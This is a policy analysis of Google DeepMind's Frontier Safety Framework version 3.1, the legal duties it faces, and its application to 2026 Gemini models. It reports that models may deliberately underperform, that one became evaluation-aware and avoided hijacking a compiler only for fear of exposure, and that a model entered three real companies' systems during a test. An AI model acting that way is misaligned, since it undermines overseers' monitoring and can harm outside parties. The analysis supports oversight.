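In *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025; copy in the policy archive AGORA), Google said that bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, Responsibility and Safety Council, and Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve response plans. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was implementing the framework. Version 3.0 dropped the governance section, and version 3.1 restored it without naming the councils.

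Other Google publications provide some of the missing information. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on long-term risks. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, as head of the AGI Safety Council. The Launch Review forum is therefore probably the governance function that approves external releases under version 3.1. It is less clear who approves high-risk internal use, since that involves no launch.

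The GovAI researcher also criticises the lack of outside accountability. Google says it will involve external experts "as needed", but does not say when it would need them, what they would do or what information they would receive. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, goes further by committing to publish Risk Reports on its models and to seek external review of those reports under certain conditions. The researcher suggests that Google could publish something similar to explain the overall level of risk from its models. This would address a weakness of a framework organised by threshold, because a model can stay just below every CCL and still pose considerable total risk.

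In the same post, the researcher praises Google for setting out the risk process more clearly, especially how it decides when to reassess a new version. The researcher also tentatively welcomes Google keeping a single framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance frameworks to meet their legal obligations, which the researcher considers unnecessary. With a single document, the public can hold Google to the same text as regulators do. But a company may then limit its voluntary promises to what it is willing to be legally bound by.

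Version 3.1 appears to have drawn little other detailed criticism. One reason may be that Google released it so quietly.

### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California enacted Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, a week after Google published version 3.0. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, which the table condenses to nine.

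| Matter the framework must cover | Closest part of version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Use of standards and industry best practice | RAND's security goals and references to other developers' frameworks |
| Thresholds for catastrophic risk, which may have several tiers | CCLs and TCLs |
| Mitigations, and their review before release or extensive internal use | The mitigation, residual risk and acceptance steps |
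| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | External experts "as needed" |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a model is substantially modified | The yearly review and the test for material capability changes |
| Protecting unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company | The recommended security levels |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Brief passages on monitoring after release |
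| Internal governance | The one-paragraph governance section |
| Risks from internal use, including models that evade oversight | The stealth TCL and the rules on high-risk internal use |

Google has not said that it wrote version 3.1 to meet these duties, so the link is an inference, but the wording supports it. Google now asks whether a new version of a model involves a "substantial modification", and it protects weights against "unauthorized modification" as well as theft. Both phrases are close to the law's wording, and neither appears in version 3.0. The change from "updated" to "reviewed" also fits, because the law requires developers to "review and, as appropriate, update" their frameworks each year.

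Version 3.1 matches the law least closely on third parties, incidents and governance. It may still comply on these points, because the law requires a developer to describe its approach but does not set a standard for how good that approach must be.

The law also makes a framework's exact wording more important, because Google must follow what it has published and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. This turns parts of a voluntary policy into enforceable commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Legal caution could be why Google dropped "reliably", though Google has not explained the change.

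California's law defines catastrophic risk more precisely than Google defines severe harm. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, when a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades control, or commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight. A chemical attack that killed 60 people with a model's expert-level help would be catastrophic under the law, but Google could still class it as "significant but not severe" and require no safety case. Google's cyber threshold is broader than the law's because it includes help to human attackers, while the law's cyberattack provision covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

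California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. The new thresholds and security level are probably material changes. Google's change list gives a reason only for the higher security level, which is meant to protect against insiders and non-state actors. The short note on Google DeepMind's blog covers only some of the changes. It is up to the state authorities to decide whether this is a sufficient justification.

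The legal duties to disclose are also firmer than Google's own commitments. In version 3.1, Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under the law, it must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. These summaries provide some of what the GovAI researcher wants from risk reports, but they don't have to cover the combined risk from all of Google's models.

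The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. In the Code's first commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable. Google's five steps and its yearly review, which also checks whether Google has followed its own framework, address this commitment fairly directly. Version 3.0 used the Code's term "systemic risk" in its section on updates, but Version 3.1 refers to "significant and severe risk" instead. Google has not explained the change.

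The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, less than four months after Google published version 3.1.

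## May to December 2026: the framework applied to Gemini models

Between May and October 2026, Google published safety findings on several models in its cheaper Flash line and on a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Only two of the five models in the table had a full assessment under version 3.1. Google cleared the other three by comparing them with a model it had already tested. The dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the short summaries the company publishes with its models.

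| Model | Date of card | Basis of the finding | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | Unlikely to reach any CCL |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests | Unlikely to reach any CCL |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | Full assessment | No TCL or CCL reached; alert thresholds reached for CBRN and cyber |
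| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Comparison with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Full assessment | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching two CCLs and one TCL |

Google does not appear to have replaced version 3.1 during this period. The September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash still calls the April edition the latest, and the October report on Argon uses the same kinds of threshold.

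### Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model card from May, mentions only CCLs, although version 3.1 had introduced TCLs a month earlier. Google still considered Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had assessed in February, its most generally capable model. It concluded that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL because it had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains over 3.1 Pro that mattered for frontier safety. Google also ran extra cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the cyber alert threshold. It found 3.5 Flash below the cyber CCL but gave no scores.

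Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeats this reasoning almost word for word, again with extra cyber tests and without TCLs. In line with version 3.1, Google compared 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last model with a full assessment, rather than with 3.5 Flash. Google also strengthened the safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse to make the model harder to jailbreak, and trained it to refuse fewer legitimate requests.

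Google assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro under version 3.0, which had a forerunner of the stealth TCL but no counterpart to the CBRN TCL. A finding that 3.6 Flash is no more dangerous than 3.1 Pro therefore does not show that either model is below the CBRN TCL. Google may have checked this without reporting it.

The claim that 3.6 Flash made no material gains is also hard to reconcile with Google's benchmark results. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On DeepSWE, which tests models on long software engineering tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. Both skills are relevant to the ML research and development domain, but Google reported extra tests only for cyber.

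The model may still have been far below the CCLs in that domain. Google could have argued that the gains were real but too small to change its earlier conclusion, an argument that the looser reassessment rule in version 3.1 allows. Instead, Google used the wording of version 3.0 and denied a material gain in any of the framework's domains.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, three weeks after 3.6 Flash (*Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*). Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), appears to be the first with a full table of results under version 3.1. The card gives conclusions rather than scores and links to a separate Frontier Safety Framework report.

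In cyber, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. This result is no longer very informative, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all crossed the same kind of threshold. It would be more useful to know how much closer each new model has come to the CCL, but the model card does not include that information. Google released 3.7 Flash with updated safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse.

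To test for harmful manipulation, Google ran studies in which people talked to the model one on one. The model somewhat influenced their beliefs and behaviour, but not enough to reach the alert threshold. Google acknowledges that such tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and that someone misusing the model could operate on a larger scale.

In ML research and development, the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help. It did not reach the alert threshold for the acceleration CCL, and Google found that it had not reached the automation CCL.

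The results for stealth and situational awareness are less reassuring. The model was about as good at stealth as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had better situational awareness. According to Google, it can tell when it is being tested but cannot get around the test's restrictions. A model must have both abilities to reach the TCL, so the finding that this one is below it now depends mostly on the stealth results. Those results could understate the model's ability if it deliberately underperformed, and the card does not mention a search for this like the one Google ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

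### The CBRN alert threshold and the lower level

Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for the CBRN CCL, but also ruled out the TCL "with reasonable confidence". This is odd, because a model close to the CCL should already have passed the lower TCL.

Google's explanations of the two findings also seem to conflict. On the TCL, it writes that the model lacks the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete "priority harm journeys" (the steps leading to an attack). On the CCL, it writes that some of the experts testing the model obtained accurate and actionable information across the full harm journey in both scenarios.

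The most likely explanation is that the alert threshold depends on what experts can get out of the model, while the TCL and CCL concern how much it would help less capable people. Both levels are about actors with low to medium resources. Google placed the model below the CCL because the average red-teaming scores were modest and because experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. An amateur would not know how to do this. If Google judged the TCL in the same way, the results are consistent, because the model can give dangerous information to someone who already knows what to ask but would not help an amateur enough to reach either level. The card supports this reading for the CCL, but does not give the same reasons for the TCL.

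Another possibility is that Google tested different scenarios for the two levels. A model might know a lot about one kind of weapon and little about another. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the CBRN CCL and TCL in separate sections and describes the CCL in terms of biological information. This is consistent with Google having used different scenarios but doesn't show that it did. It would still be strange if help with a severe biological attack did not count as help with a significant one.

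In principle, the definitions also allow a model to reach the CCL without reaching the TCL. The CCL concerns expected harm, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, while the TCL concerns a "material risk" of smaller attacks. Suppose an attack would kill ten million people, and a model raised its probability by one in 10,000. This would add 1,000 expected deaths, but the model might do almost nothing for someone planning a small attack. Nothing in the card suggests that Google reasoned this way.

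The documents contain no evidence that Google preferred the alert threshold finding because it had fewer consequences, although a TCL can block a release and an alert threshold does not. Google also had little to gain from avoiding the TCL, since it already had CBRN safeguards in place and would have been judging them itself.

Even on the most charitable reading, the new threshold did not serve its purpose for 3.7 Flash. The GovAI researcher describes TCLs as a way to trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a CCL, but the older alert threshold gave the earlier warning. Either the alert threshold must be further from the CCL than its description suggests, or the TCL must be very close to the CCL. Google could remove the anomaly by treating any model that reaches a CCL's alert threshold as having reached the TCL in the same domain, if there is one.

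### Gemini 3.8 Flash: a lighter check

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a good example of what version 3.1 calls a material capability change assessment, the lighter check that decides whether a new version needs a full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) does not use the term, but the reasoning follows the same steps:

- Google took Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had fully assessed three weeks earlier, as the point of comparison.
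- It checked whether 3.8 Flash had meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the framework's domains, and found none.
- It therefore carried over the results for 3.7 Flash and concluded that 3.8 Flash was also unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL.

This saves work when a new version is only slightly different. How much it proves depends on how far the earlier model was from the thresholds. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyber, so there was less room for error than with a model far below them. The card for 3.8 Flash does not repeat this, and it mentions no extra tests in either domain. For 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Google had cited an earlier model's cyber alert as its reason for testing further.

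Google also advertises 3.8 Flash as an advance in software engineering and agentic work, in which the model carries out long tasks on its own. Such improvements can make a model better at cyber attacks. Google says its assessments found no material change, but it published no scores that would let outsiders check this.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models, and planned to widen access to Argon while it improved the safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that the trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon without its cyber guardrails.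 This is meant to let defenders find and fix vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. Google's main protection against misuse by these users is to choose them carefully.

On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety. In the executive summary of the accompanying 217-page report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Google describes a significant step up in capability and says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth and situational awareness TCL.

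This is the most serious finding about a Gemini model since version 3.1 came out, but the word "approaching" makes it hard to interpret. Google does not say in that summary that Argon has reached any of the levels. If Argon is only approaching a CCL, alert thresholds exist to flag this situation. If Google cannot rule out that Argon has reached the CCL, caution would require treating it as though it had, with a safety case and Security Level 2+ protection for its weights.

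The wording is stranger still for the stealth TCL, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Google therefore cannot rule out that it will soon be in that position. Mowshowitz calls the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". The three thresholds in the summary also omit the CBRN TCL, so Argon seems to raise the same puzzle as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Argon may be close to the higher CBRN threshold, but Google does not list the lower one.

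Besides issuing a warning, Google added mitigations and built a platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to their actions. The report covers tests of whether the safeguards detect cyber and CBRN misuse and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Version 3.1 calls for this kind of evidence when Google assesses residual risk.

Google also added three broader assessments, covering how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of its models, and Argon's inclination to misbehave. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research, though AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. These assessments partly provide the picture of overall risk that the GovAI researcher had asked for. Mowshowitz points out that running many tests and then making an overall judgement can lead a company to a sensible conclusion if it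 takes safety seriously, but offers little protection if it does not.

The evidence on stealth is mixed. Google calls chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and avoids training Argon directly against its monitors, since this could teach the model to hide its reasoning. But Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models. In one example, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because doing so would make it a famous case of a deceptive AI in a research paper. This reason might not apply if the model believed that nobody was watching.

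On 23 November, Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model in Google DeepMind's index of model cards, so there was no later Gemini 4 card to compare its results with.

### The Irregular test

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. The model was supposed to work offline on a fictional company, but it had internet access by mistake. Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed similar incidents in tests by Irregular.

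Google said the model stopped in all three cases once it detected that it had reached real companies, and that it caused no harm. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reported that Google did not consider this misalignment. Google made sure the three companies knew what had happened, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. It saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

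Stopping was better than carrying on, but the model stopped only after it had gained access. Google's explanation was that the model thought the companies' websites were part of the test. A model that makes this mistake may do things to real systems that it would otherwise refuse to do. Researchers usually worry about a different problem, that a model will behave better when it knows it is being tested.

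Version 3.1 offers little guidance for such a case. Google may consider incidents when it assesses a model, but its aim of informing governments applies only to models at a CCL, and Google had not found any Gemini model to be at one. In the statements these outlets reported, Google did not link the incident to the framework.

The outlets also do not identify the Gemini model involved, so it is unclear whether the test was part of any of Google's published assessments. Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, about two weeks before Google published the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google does not mention the incident in the card's cyber entry.
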